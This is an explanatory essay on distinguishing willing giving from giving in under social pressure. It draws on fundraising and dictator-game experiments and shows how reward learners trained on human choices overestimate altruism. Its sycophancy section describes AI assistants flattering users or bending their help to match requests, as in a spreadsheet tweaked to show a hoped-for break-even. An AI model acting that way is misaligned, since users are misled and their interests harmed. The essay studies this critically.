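# Telling altruism from compliance with requests when rewards are inferred from human behaviour

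## Two reasons for saying yes to a request

People often help because someone asked them to, and an observer who sees only the help cannot tell how much they cared about the person or cause that received it. A householder who gives $10 to a doorstep collector for a children's hospital may want the hospital to have the money, or she may have no strong feelings about the hospital and simply dislike saying no to someone standing in front of her. Her response to advance notice of the visit could help distinguish these motives, because she would welcome the notice if she wanted to give, but might arrange to be out if she only disliked refusing.

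The difference matters to psychologists and economists because it bears on how generous people are, and on whether fundraising leaves donors better or worse off. It also matters in artificial intelligence (AI), where a common way to teach a system what people want is to have it learn from their choices. The $10 is then evidence about the householder's values, and someone has to decide whether it shows altruism or compliance with the request.

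### Altruism, warm glow and giving in

Wanting to give covers two motives, altruism and warm glow. Altruism is concern for the recipient's welfare as an end. An altruistic householder gives $10 so that sick children will have better care. Warm glow is economists' term for the satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving, whatever it does for the recipient. Suppose the householder hears that a rich neighbour has just covered everything the hospital could use this year. She then has no altruistic reason to add $10, but warm glow gives her as much reason as before.

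The third motive is the dislike of refusing. *Giving Versus Giving In* (Cain, Dana and Newman, 2014) uses "giving" for helpful acts that people do willingly, and "giving in" for those they do reluctantly, often because of social pressure or obligation. People who give in would have preferred not to be asked. The distinction doesn't depend on the size of the gift or how much good it does.

Most experiments sort these three motives into two groups. *Altruism and Social Pressure in Giving*, a summary of work by the economists Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier, groups altruism and warm glow together as reasons people like to give, and contrasts both with the motive of people who would rather not give but dislike saying no. Psychologists have often divided the motives differently. In *Reluctant altruism and peer pressure*, Reyniers and Bhalla (2013) describe a long-running debate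 over whether people give to increase the welfare of others or to gain rewards and avoid punishments for themselves. That division puts warm glow in the same group as giving in, since both serve the giver.

Economists usually offer people an exit option, a chance to avoid a request before anyone makes it. An altruist and a warm-glow giver will both decline to use it, so evidence that someone gave willingly does not by itself show that she cared about the hospital.

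The pressure to say yes can come from within as well as from the person asking. Vu and Molho (2025), in *Reluctant altruism*, separate shame, which concerns how others see a person, from guilt, which concerns her own moral standards and can arise in private too. They count a gift made from either as giving in. Lin, Schaumberg and Reich (2016), in *Sidestepping the rock and the hard place*, describe the private pressure in more detail. Some people comply gladly and some refuse easily, but others expect to be unhappy either way, because complying takes money or time and refusing leads to self-reproach, even if no one will ever know. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* (2024) describes the same dilemma as a choice between losing money and losing a good image of oneself, in one's own eyes or in other people's. The term "social pressure cost" refers to the loss a person suffers from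 refusing or giving too little in front of the asker, so it covers only the pressure that depends on an audience.

Guilt and warm glow can be confused because both concern how the giver feels about herself, but only warm glow leaves her happier than if she had never been asked. If the householder pays $10 to escape guilt, she feels, at best, as she did before the bell rang, and she is $10 poorer.

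### Willing sharers, reluctant sharers and non-sharers

Motives are hard to observe, so Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2006), in *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences*, classify people by what they do in two situations. Their setting is the dictator game, in which one participant receives a sum of money and decides how much of it, if any, to pass to another, who has no say. In the second version the participant may leave the game and take a fixed payment, and the would-be recipient never learns that there was anything to share. The types are easiest to define when leaving pays exactly as much as the sum on the table:

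- A willing sharer passes on some money when she is in the game, and she chooses to be in it.
- A reluctant sharer also passes on some money when she is in the game, but leaves if she can.
- A non-sharer keeps everything. If he is purely selfish, he has no reason to prefer either staying or leaving.

Lazear and colleagues state this with a utility function U(D, x, y), a number for how well off the person is by her own lights. Here x is the money she keeps, y is the money the other person gets, and D is 1 if the situation allows sharing and 0 if it does not. Let w be the sum she starts with. For a reluctant sharer, the best split available in the game has y above zero, and yet

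max U(1, x, w − x) < U(0, w, 0),

where the maximum runs over all the amounts x she could keep. For a willing sharer the inequality points the other way.

D is needed in the formula to account for reluctant sharers. If utility depended only on how much money each person ends up with, a person in the game could always keep everything and get exactly what leaving would have given her, so she could never strictly prefer to leave. Reluctant sharers can exist only if being in the situation matters to people apart from the money.

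In the doorstep example, there are three outcomes to rank: giving, refusing, and nobody ringing the bell. Willing and reluctant sharers both prefer giving to refusing, but the willing sharer also prefers giving to nobody ringing, while the reluctant sharer would rather nobody rang. A list of who gave and who refused, however long, doesn't show how anyone ranks that third outcome.

Willing and reluctant sharers can each have several motives, so the distinction between them is not the same as the one between altruists and people under pressure. Willing sharers may act from altruism, warm glow, a dislike of inequality, or a wish to prove to themselves that they are good people. Reluctant sharers may feel shame or guilt, but Lazear and colleagues also allow for what they call "emotional altruism", an unwillingness to hurt the other person's feelings by saying no. That is a kind of concern for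 someone, though in the doorstep case it is concern for the collector rather than the children.

*Out of Sight or Out of Mind* (Spurlino, 2022) raises a more awkward possibility, that the request itself makes people more altruistic for a while. Someone who knows this about herself might avoid collectors as a dieter avoids bakeries. She would count as a reluctant sharer, even though she would care about the recipient when she gave. A request can also tell people about a need they had not known of, which is another reason why giving more when asked need not be mere compliance.

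Some non-sharers also feel the pressure but resist it, and they too would prefer not to be asked. A count of reluctant sharers omits them, so it understates how many people find requests unwelcome.

### How machines infer what people want

Preference learning is any method that uses people's choices, demonstrations or ratings to estimate what they want. Two versions matter most for telling altruism from compliance.

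The older method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and a program finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is appealing because people find it hard to write their preferences down. The method assumes that the person acts roughly optimally. The program considers many candidate reward functions, works out how someone pursuing each of them would behave, and favours those under which the observed behaviour was likely.

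Because people make mistakes, researchers often assume that a person chooses better options more often, but doesn't always choose the best one. In the usual "Boltzmann" model, the odds of choosing one option over another are exp(β × the difference in reward), where β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If a householder gives to nine collectors out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and with β set to 1 the inferred reward for giving is about 2.2 units higher than for refusing. The calculation is correct, but whether those 2.2 units represent the hospital's welfare or her relief on the doorstep depends on which of the two the programmer included in the reward function.

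The second version is behind most chatbots. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to predict their picks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the standard formula is a logit model, which economists have long used to analyse choices between two alternatives. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

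P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Developers fit the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons, but they model the choices in the same way. According to the survey, a score fitted to many raters depends on who did the rating and how the method pools people who disagree, so it is not a neutral "human preference".

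Both versions assume that choices reveal what people value, an idea economists call revealed preference. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences in place of values, which they never define. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) states the corresponding assumption that raters express their preferences rationally and in line with their long-term aims.

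In defence of revealed preference, it often does not matter why people choose as they do. A charity that wants to forecast next year's doorstep takings can ignore motives, provided it keeps sending collectors. Motives matter when someone uses the learned preferences in a situation without a collector, for instance to let a system decide how much of the householder's money should go to the hospital. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) attributes the problem to the reward function, which can record that a person values an outcome but not why. If she values handing over $10 only because it ends the conversation, a system with that information would look for a cheaper way to end it.

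### Sycophancy

When people use an AI assistant, the roles are reversed. The human asks and the machine helps, and human approval in training shapes the help it gives. An assistant that pleases the user at the expense of what is true or good for the user behaves like the householder who gives in, though it need not feel awkward about refusing, or feel anything at all.

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which is a slightly unfortunate word. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) explain that it comes from ancient Athens, where it referred to people who made false accusations for personal advantage, and that it implies human motives. AI researchers measure outputs instead, and Batzner and colleagues would prefer a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that don't ask how people perceive the answers.

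Even as a description of outputs, "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it broadly as unwarranted agreement with users, and lists some of the behaviours researchers have measured under that name: accepting false statements of fact, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they frame a problem. A model could do badly on one of these and well on another.

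In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter rule with three conditions. The user must signal a belief, preference or self-image; the answer must shift towards that signal; and the shift must make the answer a worse guide to the truth, for example by leaving out a correction. Warmth alone does not count, nor does agreeing with a user who is right. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. A user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The answer can praise the poem if it also mentions the pattern and suggests an improvement, but praise that leaves out the pattern breaks the rule.

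An assistant can also fail its user without saying anything false. Sycophantic helping is help that follows the request, or the asker's approval, even where it does not serve the asker's interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a fitting early description by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, of people who "satisfy the letter of your instructions regardless of long-term consequences". Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a spreadsheet showing that her shop will break even by June, and the assistant adjusts the sales assumptions until it does. Even if every assumption is labelled and every sum is correct, she may sign a lease she cannot afford. To test for this, a researcher would hold the shopkeeper's interests fixed, vary what she asks for or seems to hope for, and see whether the help still serves those interests or changes to match the request or hope. A request is usually good evidence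 of what would help, so the test has to use cases where it isn't.

Two questions remain. The first is how much human helping is giving in, and the second is what a system learns from it, whether that system is a program inferring people's values from their behaviour or an assistant trained on their approval. Answering the first does not settle the second. People could constantly give in to collectors on their doorsteps without affecting a chatbot's training data, because a rater comparing two answers on a screen has nobody to turn away. Even if nobody ever gave in, chatbots could still become sycophantic if raters simply like answers that agree with them.

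## A model of giving under pressure, and how a reward learner misreads it

To work out how badly a program could misjudge the householder's motives, we need a formula that includes both her wish to give and her dislike of refusing, and a rough size for each. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) has such a formula, with sizes estimated from a door-to-door fundraising experiment in the towns around Chicago.

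### The three terms

In slightly simplified form, someone who gives g dollars to a collector at her door has the utility

U(g) = (W − g) + a·v(g) − S·(10 − g).

W is her wealth, so W − g is the money she keeps for everything else, including other charities. When estimating the model, DellaVigna and colleagues count each dollar kept as one unit of utility, which is a fair approximation when only a few dollars are at stake. Every gain or loss in the model therefore has a dollar value.

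The middle term is what she gets out of giving. The function v rises with the gift, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and the parameter a measures how much giving to this charity matters to her. DellaVigna and colleagues call this parameter "altruism", but it also covers warm glow and prestige, and it can reflect how good she thinks the charity is.

DellaVigna and colleagues use the natural logarithm ln(Γ + g) for v, where Γ sets how quickly the satisfaction from each further dollar falls. Someone who cared only about the hospital's work would value her tenth dollar nearly as much as her first, since neither makes much difference to a hospital's budget, so her Γ would be very large. The estimate is only 10.61, which means that a donor who has given $10 values a further dollar about half as much as the first. They interpret this as a sign of warm glow more than of pure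 altruism.

The last term is the social pressure cost, which applies only while the collector is present and only to gifts under $10. DellaVigna and colleagues chose $10 because it was the median donation and many gifts were for exactly that amount. For a local children's hospital, they estimate that refusing outright costs a person $3.75, so S is 0.375 for each dollar the gift falls short of $10. In their main estimates, S is the same for everyone.

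Pressure of this kind works like a discount. Each dollar she gives, up to the tenth, relieves 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort, so its net cost to her is 62.5 cents. A person with a = 0 still refuses, because a dollar buys only 37.5 cents' worth of relief. At these estimates, nobody gives from pressure alone. Pressure increases the gifts of people who like the charity, and it leads people who like it a little to give when they otherwise wouldn't.

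This is a limit of the model, since it leaves out the householder who is indifferent to the hospital but gives anyway. She would give if S were above 1, but then even people who disliked the charity might give. She would also give if any gift, however small, removed the discomfort, but then collectors should receive many single coins.

### Two donors

Once the collector is at the door, a donor keeps adding dollars until the next one is worth less to her than it costs. The next dollar is worth a/(10.61 + g), and below $10 it costs 0.625. Setting the two equal gives

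g = a/0.625 − 10.61,

for gifts between $0 and $10. Without pressure the dollar costs its full price, and the rule becomes g = a − 10.61.

A donor with a = 12 gives 19.20 − 10.61 = $8.59 when asked at the door. Without pressure she would have given $1.39. The visit leaves her about $2.00 worse off than if nobody had rung the bell. She gives up $8.59 and gets satisfaction worth 12 × ln(19.2/10.61), or about $7.12. She also falls $1.41 short of the $10 that would have ended the pressure, which costs her another 53 cents. Giving was still her best choice once the bell rang, because refusing would have cost her $3.75.

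A donor with a = 8 gives $2.19, but would have given nothing without pressure. The visit leaves her about $3.62 worse off, only 13 cents less than if she had refused.

The table applies the same arithmetic to six donors. Its last column gives the value of a that a program would infer from the gift if its model had no pressure term.

| True a | Gift when asked | Gift without pressure | Effect of the visit on the donor | Inferred a |
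|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 | 10.6 or less |
| 8 | $2.19 | $0 | −$3.62 | 12.8 |
| 12 | $8.59 | $1.39 | −$2.00 | 19.2 |
| 14 | $10.00 | $3.39 | −$0.70 | 20.6 |
| 16 | $10.00 | $5.39 | +$0.62 | 20.6 |
| 22 | $11.39 | $11.39 | +$4.65 | 22.0 |

People whose *a* is below about 6.6 refuse. Those between 6.6 and about 12.9 give less than $10. Those between 12.9 and 20.6 all give exactly $10, because the discount stops at $10 and an eleventh dollar would cost them the full price. Those above 20.6 give more than $10, and pressure doesn't change the amount.

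### What a learner infers

Suppose designers use an inverse reinforcement learning program to explain the $8.59 gift, with a reward function that includes the money the donor keeps and her satisfaction from giving, but not the pressure. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the program has the correct v and treats her gift as the best amount she could have chosen. It then infers that a is 10.61 + 8.59 = 19.2, the value at which $8.59 is the ideal gift for someone paying full price. Her true a is 12. For the donor who gives $2.19, the program infers 12.8 when the true value is 8.

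Both answers are 60% too high, as is the answer for every gift between $0 and $10, because the program ignores the discount. It assumes that each dollar given cost the donor a dollar, when it cost her 62.5 cents, and 1/0.625 is 1.6. The error is the same whatever the shape of v, because the donor stops where a·v′(g), the value to her of giving one more dollar, equals 0.625, while the program assumes she stopped where it equals 1. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If she gives $8.59 to the same collector every month for ten years, the program will only become more confident in its answer of 19.2.

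The 60% overestimate depends on the estimate of S, which is uncertain. DellaVigna and colleagues re-estimated their model with other assumptions about how a varies across households. With a lognormal distribution, the cost of refusing falls to $2.42 and the overestimate would be 32%. With an exponential distribution, the cost rises to $5.00 and the program's estimate would be double the true figure. The exponential version fits the data slightly worse than the main one, but the lognormal version fits almost exactly as well, so the data give little reason to prefer 60% to 32%.

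The error doesn't cancel when the program compares one charity with another, because some charities are harder to refuse. The experiment also raised money for an out-of-state research centre on natural hazards, for which the estimated cost of refusing was only $1.44. Someone with a = 12 for both charities would give $8.59 to the hospital and $3.41 to the research centre. The program would infer a = 19.2 for the hospital and a = 14.0 for the research centre. Its estimates would imply that she values giving to the hospital 37% more, when she values the two equally.

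The mistake matters if the program goes on to manage the first donor's charitable budget, with no collector involved. It would send the hospital $8.59, leaving her $1.47 worse off than if it sent nothing, whereas a gift of $1.39 would leave her 9 cents better off. These figures assume that she enjoys a gift made on her behalf as much as one she hands over herself, and she may not if a is mostly warm glow. DellaVigna and colleagues set the satisfaction from giving by post to zero in their estimates, because almost nobody gave that way.

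They also ran something close to this experiment on their own data, by refitting the model with S fixed at zero. The share of households with no liking for the hospital fell from 75% to 72%, and the average a among the rest rose from 12.8 to 14.2. That rise is much smaller than 60%, probably because the average includes people who gave more than $10, whom the omission doesn't affect, and many who gave nothing. But the error of the fit more than quadrupled, because a model without pressure can't explain why households went out of their way to avoid the collector. Data on gifts alone would not have exposed the problem, since any positive gift can be explained perfectly by some value of a.

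### Why a chance to avoid the collector helps

Each gift under $10 gives one equation, a = (1 − S)(10.61 + g), with two unknowns, a and S. A gift of $8.59 fits equally well a donor with a = 12 and S = 0.375, a donor with a = 19.2 who feels no pressure, and any number of donors in between. But the visit leaves the first donor about $2.00 worse off and the second about $2.80 better off. Statistically, a and S are not identifiable from such gifts, because no number of them would determine the two values.

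Knowing S would help only partly. At S = 0.375, everyone who gives less than $10 would rather not have been asked, and everyone who gives more is glad of the visit. But a gift of exactly $10 could come from either kind of donor. Donors with a = 14 and a = 16 both give $10, though the visit leaves the first about 70 cents worse off and the second 62 cents better off. The break-even point is about a = 15.1.

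A large set of gifts does contain one clue to S. If pressure ends at $10, unusually many people should give exactly $10, and DellaVigna and colleagues use that cluster in their estimates. The cluster is weak evidence by itself, because people like round numbers. Gifts also clustered at $5, where the model does not predict a cluster.

If the donor can arrange not to meet the collector, she chooses between the visit and no visit, and her utility from no visit doesn't include S. She avoids the collector whenever the visit would leave her worse off. The donor with a = 14 therefore avoids the collector and the donor with a = 16 stays, so avoidance distinguishes two people whose gifts were identical.

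For donors who would give $8.59, the effect of the visit works out at $2.80 − $12.80 × S. If such a donor declines a free chance to avoid the collector, her S must be below about 0.22 and her a above about 15. If she takes it, the reverse holds. A yes or no therefore narrows the range but doesn't settle the values. A price would do so: if she would pay up to $2.00 to avoid the visit, and no more, then S is 0.375 and a is 12. (This still takes the shape of v as known, and the estimate of Γ is imprecise.)

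In practice, avoiding a visit usually takes effort and may not work. In the model, a person who has noticed an advance warning can change her chance of answering the door, but larger changes take increasingly more effort. At the estimated values, the chance is 41.4% plus 4 percentage points for each dollar she expects to gain from the visit. The donor with a = 12 and S = 0.375 would answer about 33% of the time, and the donor with a = 19.2 and no pressure about 53%. One unanswered door is therefore almost no evidence about the person, so researchers have to compare groups of households that received a warning with groups that did not.

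They also need data on the gifts, because avoidance alone doesn't distinguish reluctant givers from people who would have given nothing. The donor with a = 4 avoids the collector too, since refusing would cost her $3.75. A household that successfully avoids the collector never reveals which of the two it was.

### What avoidance has to mean

This reasoning treats avoidance as a sign that the person expects the request itself to leave her worse off. That works only if she can predict her own behaviour, as DellaVigna and colleagues assume. But if the donor with a = 12 reads the warning and imagines that she will feel no pressure, she expects to give $1.39 and come out 9 cents ahead, so she doesn't try to avoid the visit. Then the collector arrives and she gives $8.59. Anyone who relied on her failure to avoid him would mistake her for a willing giver.

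The request itself may also make her more generous for a while, so that her preferences at the door differ from those she had when she read the warning leaflet. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that in this case their method measures her preferences when she read the leaflet.

Avoiding the collector must also not cause the discomfort that refusing does. But a householder who hides may still feel guilty, because she knows why she is hiding. If that guilt is as bad for her as losing a dollar, the donor with a = 14 will not hide, because the visit leaves her only 70 cents worse off. She will then give $10 and look just like the donor with a = 16. As a result, the number of people who avoid the collector will understate the number who would rather not be asked. The same happens if people give in order to look generous and avoiding the collector makes them look less so. DellaVigna and colleagues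 doubt that this concern with looking generous explains their results, because many households ticked a "do not disturb" box that the collector, and possibly the neighbours, could see.

The opposite error arises if people avoid collectors for reasons unrelated to the request, such as a lack of time or a fear of strangers. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate from a parallel experiment with doorstep surveys that these households valued an hour of their time at about $81. At that rate a three-minute conversation costs about $4, which is more than the $2.80 that the unpressured donor with a = 19.2 gains from giving, so she would avoid the collector. A program that took avoidance as a sign of pressure would then misclassify her as a reluctant giver.

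DellaVigna and colleagues answer that such a donor, having learned of the appeal from the leaflet, should give by post or online instead, and that people hardly ever did. This is good evidence that few of the people who avoided the collectors cared about the hospital itself. It is weaker evidence about people who enjoy giving in person. Someone whose warm glow depends on handing over the money has no reason to post a cheque, even if she only dislikes the time collectors take.

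The warning also must not change her opinion of the charity. If a leaflet on the doorknob makes the hospital look pushy, it lowers *a* itself. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that a worse opinion should have reduced gifts of every size, but the drop they found was among small gifts.

### When pressure depends on expectations

The fixed $10 in the pressure term is a simplification, and a rival account replaces it with what the other person expects. This account belongs to psychological game theory, a branch of game theory in which a person's utility can depend on beliefs as well as on what happens. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, introduce it with a traveller who takes a taxi from the airport and feels guilty if she lets the driver down. If she has M dollars in her wallet, tips t, and the driver expects τ, her utility is

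(M − t) − θ·max(τ − t, 0),

where θ measures how much each dollar of the driver's disappointment bothers her. The second term has the same shape as the pressure term, with θ in place of S and the driver's expectation in place of $10. If θ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. If it is below 1, she tips nothing.

A program that learned this traveller's values from her tips would wrongly conclude that she cares more about taxi drivers in countries where large tips are customary. Her tips reflect what she thinks drivers expect, and they show little about her values except that θ is above 1.

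Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, apply the idea to a dictator game with $10 to divide. Suppose the participant thinks the recipient expects $5, and each dollar of difference between the expected and actual gift reduces the value of the outcome to her by k dollars. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 5k to her. Suppose the experimenter also offers her $9 to leave, and the recipient will never hear about the game if she accepts. The recipient would then expect nothing, so leaving is worth the full $9 to her. If k is between 0.2 and 1, she gives nothing when she has to play, but she will give up a dollar to avoid playing.

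The fixed-pressure model also allows for people who refuse and would pay to avoid being asked, so we can't use that behaviour to tell which account is right. The two accounts make different predictions when the collector's expectations change and the rest of the situation stays the same. Suppose the donor with a = 12 learns that the collector hopes for only $5. If pressure stops at whatever the collector expects, she gives $5, because each further dollar would cost her a full dollar without relieving any pressure. If pressure always stops at $10, she still gives $8.59.

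The accounts also differ on when avoidance works. DellaVigna and colleagues tie pressure to the collector's presence, so not answering the door ends it. If pressure depends on expectations, not answering helps only if it leads the collector to expect less. A collector who has received $10 every December for years will be disappointed whether the householder refuses or hides. The householder might as well answer and give, and an observer would take her for a willing giver. If the recipient will never know that there was anything to give, the recipient expects nothing from the start, and a person who cares only about those expectations has no reason to pay for an exit. Dana and colleagues based an experiment on that prediction.

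Expectations can affect giving through guilt or through concern for reputation, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish the two. In their model of guilt, a giver feels guilty when she leaves the other person with less than he expected, whether or not he finds out that she is responsible. A giver concerned with her image cares what he can infer about her. If the collector carries a sealed tin and can't tell a coin from a banknote, guilt should lead her to give as much as before, while concern for her image would let her drop in just a penny.

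Neither formula limits what people may expect. Battigalli and Dufwenberg concede that this is unrealistic, because a driver who hoped for everything in the traveller's wallet might annoy her so much that she would enjoy tipping nothing.

This account is awkward for anyone inferring values from behaviour because τ is a belief, which they can't observe directly. Some economists committed to revealed preference distrust utility functions that contain beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg think this objection has little merit, and point out that experimenters can ask people what they believe, for instance by paying recipients to guess what they will get and givers to guess the recipients' guesses. But a donor who gave $10 because she likes the hospital may assume that everyone expects $10, and her gift would then explain her belief instead of the other way round. Some experimenters avoid this problem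 by telling givers, before they choose, what the recipient actually guessed. The recipient must not know in advance that the giver will see his guess, or he would have a reason to exaggerate.

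## Laboratory experiments that let people avoid the request

Economists use the dictator game to measure generosity because it removes most of the selfish reasons for giving. One participant, the dictator, divides some money between herself and a stranger. They play once and neither learns the other's name, so the dictator can't be buying a favour or avoiding revenge. Dictators still give away 20% to 30% of the money on average, and many economists took this as evidence that people care about others' welfare or about fair outcomes. Dana and colleagues suspected that many dictators gave only because they thought the recipient expected it, so they offered dictators the option of leaving the game.

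These laboratory experiments had a precedent in a telephone experiment that Samuel Gaertner published in 1973. A caller whose accent suggested he was Black rang white liberals and conservatives, said he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

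### Giving up a dollar to leave quietly

In the first study by Dana and colleagues, 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University decided how to divide $10, expecting the recipient to see the rules of the game. Before the recipients were told about the game, the experimenters unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 to leave. If the dictator accepted, the recipient, who was in the same room for an unrelated task, would get nothing and never learn about the game. Eleven dictators accepted, including nine who had planned to give something. How much dictators had planned to give was almost unrelated to whether they left.

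Preferences over money alone don't explain these exits. Exiting left the dictator with $9 and the recipient with nothing, but a dictator who stayed could have kept $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain the exits either, because a split of $9 and $1 is more equal than $9 and nothing.

The dictators might have left for reasons unconnected with the recipient's expectations. Leaving may have relieved them of responsibility for the recipient, they may have liked having no decision to make, or people may tend to accept whatever an experimenter offers. Dana and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 45 dictators, 24 of whom played a private version of the game. Recipients in that version got any money with a note thanking them for their time, and never learned that another participant had chosen the amount. If any of the three reasons explained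 the exits, dictators should have left both versions at about the same rate. But 9 of 21 left the standard game, and only 1 of 24 left the private one.

This is strong evidence that people leave because of what the recipient will know, but there is weaker evidence that they give for the same reason. The average gift was $1.79 in the private game and $2.67 in the standard game, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Thirteen of the 24 dictators in the private game gave something even though the recipient could neither thank nor blame them, and none of the 13 took the exit when offered it. They may have cared about the recipient, enjoyed giving, or wanted to live up to their own standards.

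Across both studies, 17 of the 43 people who had planned to give in the standard game left instead. Including those who had planned to keep everything, 20 of 61 people left, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 45%.

### What people would accept to leave

A fixed offer of $9 identifies only the people who would give up at least a dollar to leave. In *Is generosity involuntary?*, Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2007) instead asked each dictator to name the lowest sum they would accept to leave. According to Lazear and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, 119 students at a university in Stockholm named this sum after dividing 100 Swedish kronor (about $14 at the time). The experimenter then drew a sum at random. If it was at least as high as the sum a student had named, the student received the drawn sum and did not play. Otherwise the game went ahead. Students did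 best by answering truthfully, because their answer affected whether they left but not how much they got for leaving.

The average price for leaving was 82% of the sum to be divided. A selfish student should have asked for the full 100 kronor, since she could keep that much by staying, and a student who liked the outcome of sharing should have asked for more. Only 36% of students asked for 100 kronor or more.

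Forty of the 119 students would have left for 50 kronor or less. A student who had planned an even split would take home 50 kronor either way, so leaving for that amount would cost the recipient 50 kronor and only spare her from having to divide the money. Twelve students would not have left even for 140 kronor, and they gave the recipient an average of 43 of their 100 kronor. Their behaviour is hard to explain if all giving is reluctant.

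The Stockholm students seem much keener to leave than the dictators in Pittsburgh. At a price of 90 kronor, 63% would have left, compared with a third of the dictators whom Dana and colleagues offered $9 out of $10. Confusion may explain some of the difference. Thirty students named a price above 40 kronor but no higher than 50, and some of them may have reported what they expected to take home from the game instead of what playing it was worth to them.

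### When leaving is free

In the first experiment by Lazear and colleagues, with 168 dictators in Berkeley and Barcelona, half the participants went to another room to fill in a questionnaire. Some of those who stayed had to divide 10 dollars or euros with someone from that room, while others could either do the same or quietly take the full 10 without playing. This option cut the number of sharers by about half, and the average gift fell from 1.94 to about 0.92.

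The table shows how many dictators gave something in the standard game of Dana and colleagues and in three experiments by Lazear and colleagues.

| Experiment | Gave when they had to play | Gave when they could leave | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues, standard game | 70% of 61 | 43% of the same 61 | $1 |
| Lazear and colleagues, Berkeley | 64% of 45 | 38% of 76 | none |
| Berkeley, after a kindness from the recipient | 88% of 26 | 65% of 63 | none |
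| Berkeley, after an unkindness from the recipient | 32% of 28 | 21% of 75 | none |
| Pittsburgh, same people in both rounds | 74% of 94 | 30% of the same 94 | none |

In the experiment in the third row, the future recipient began with $2 and could give $1 to the future dictator, without knowing that the dictator would later have $10 to divide. Receiving the dollar made dictators more generous whether or not they could leave. But the option to leave still reduced the share who gave by 23 percentage points, close to the 26 points in the ordinary game, so gratitude did not eliminate reluctance. When the recipient had kept both dollars, a fifth of the dictators who could have left chose to play and gave him nothing, apparently because they wanted him to know that they had given nothing.

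The Pittsburgh experiment followed the same people across two rounds, so they can be sorted into types. Everyone had to play the first round but could leave the second, and more than half of those who gave something in the first round left. Of all the dictators, 41% were reluctant sharers, 29% were willing sharers, and a little under a quarter shared nothing in either round. The order of the rounds was the same for everyone, so some people may have left the second because they felt they had given enough in the first. The Berkeley and Barcelona experiment avoids that problem because each dictator made only one decision, and the exit reduced sharing there too.

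In half of the Pittsburgh sessions, dictators knew that they would have to hand the recipient the result in person. When dictators had to play, 81% gave in these sessions, compared with 67% in the anonymous ones. When they could leave, only 25% gave, compared with 35% in the anonymous sessions. We would expect this if facing someone makes it harder to refuse them and more attractive to avoid them. But the differences in the amounts given were small enough to be due to chance.

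The size of a gift was an unreliable guide to whether the giver wanted to play. Lazear and colleagues were surprised to find that letting people opt out removed some of the most generous gifts in their first experiment. In Pittsburgh, willing sharers had given an average of $4.46 in the compulsory round, and reluctant sharers $3.10. A large gift therefore made it more likely that the giver was willing, but many people who gave a lot would rather not have played.

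### Paying people to enter, and charging them

If reluctant sharers dislike the situation, enough money should bring them back into the game. In later rounds of the Pittsburgh experiment, Lazear and colleagues raised the sum in the game step by step but kept the payment for staying out at $10. People who had given little or nothing returned first. Among reluctant sharers, someone who had given $5 in the compulsory round was about 33 percentage points less likely to enter than someone who had given $1. This makes sense if the larger givers expected to give generously again, because they would then keep less of the money.

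As a result, a $1 bonus for entering lowered the average gift among entrants from $2.88 to $2.22. Total giving rose because more people entered. In the face-to-face sessions, where the sum in the game eventually reached $20, everyone entered.

In another experiment, 54 dictators could divide $10 or take $11 and stay out. Only 12 entered, but they gave $3.50 on average, compared with $2.21 among people who had to play. Lazear and colleagues found the same pattern in the Stockholm data, where students who demanded more than the sum in the game to stay out also gave more.

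When generosity is estimated only from people who chose to be in a position to give, the same population can look mean or generous depending on what it cost to enter. An observer who knows the price can correct for this and also learn something about motives. Someone who gives up a dollar for the chance to share is unlikely to be giving in to pressure from the recipient, because she could have avoided that pressure and kept more money.

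### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid the discomfort of refusing by not finding out whether anyone needs their help. In 2007 Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment on what they called "moral wiggle room". Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, describe the original and a replication of their own. A dictator chooses between two options:

- Option A pays her $6 and the recipient $1.
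- Option B pays each of them $5.

In the original experiment, 74% of dictators who saw these payoffs gave up a dollar and chose B. A second group saw only their own payoffs. A coin toss had decided whether the recipient's payoffs were as above or reversed, in which case A was better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but about half didn't. When A did hurt the recipient, only 37% of the second group chose B.

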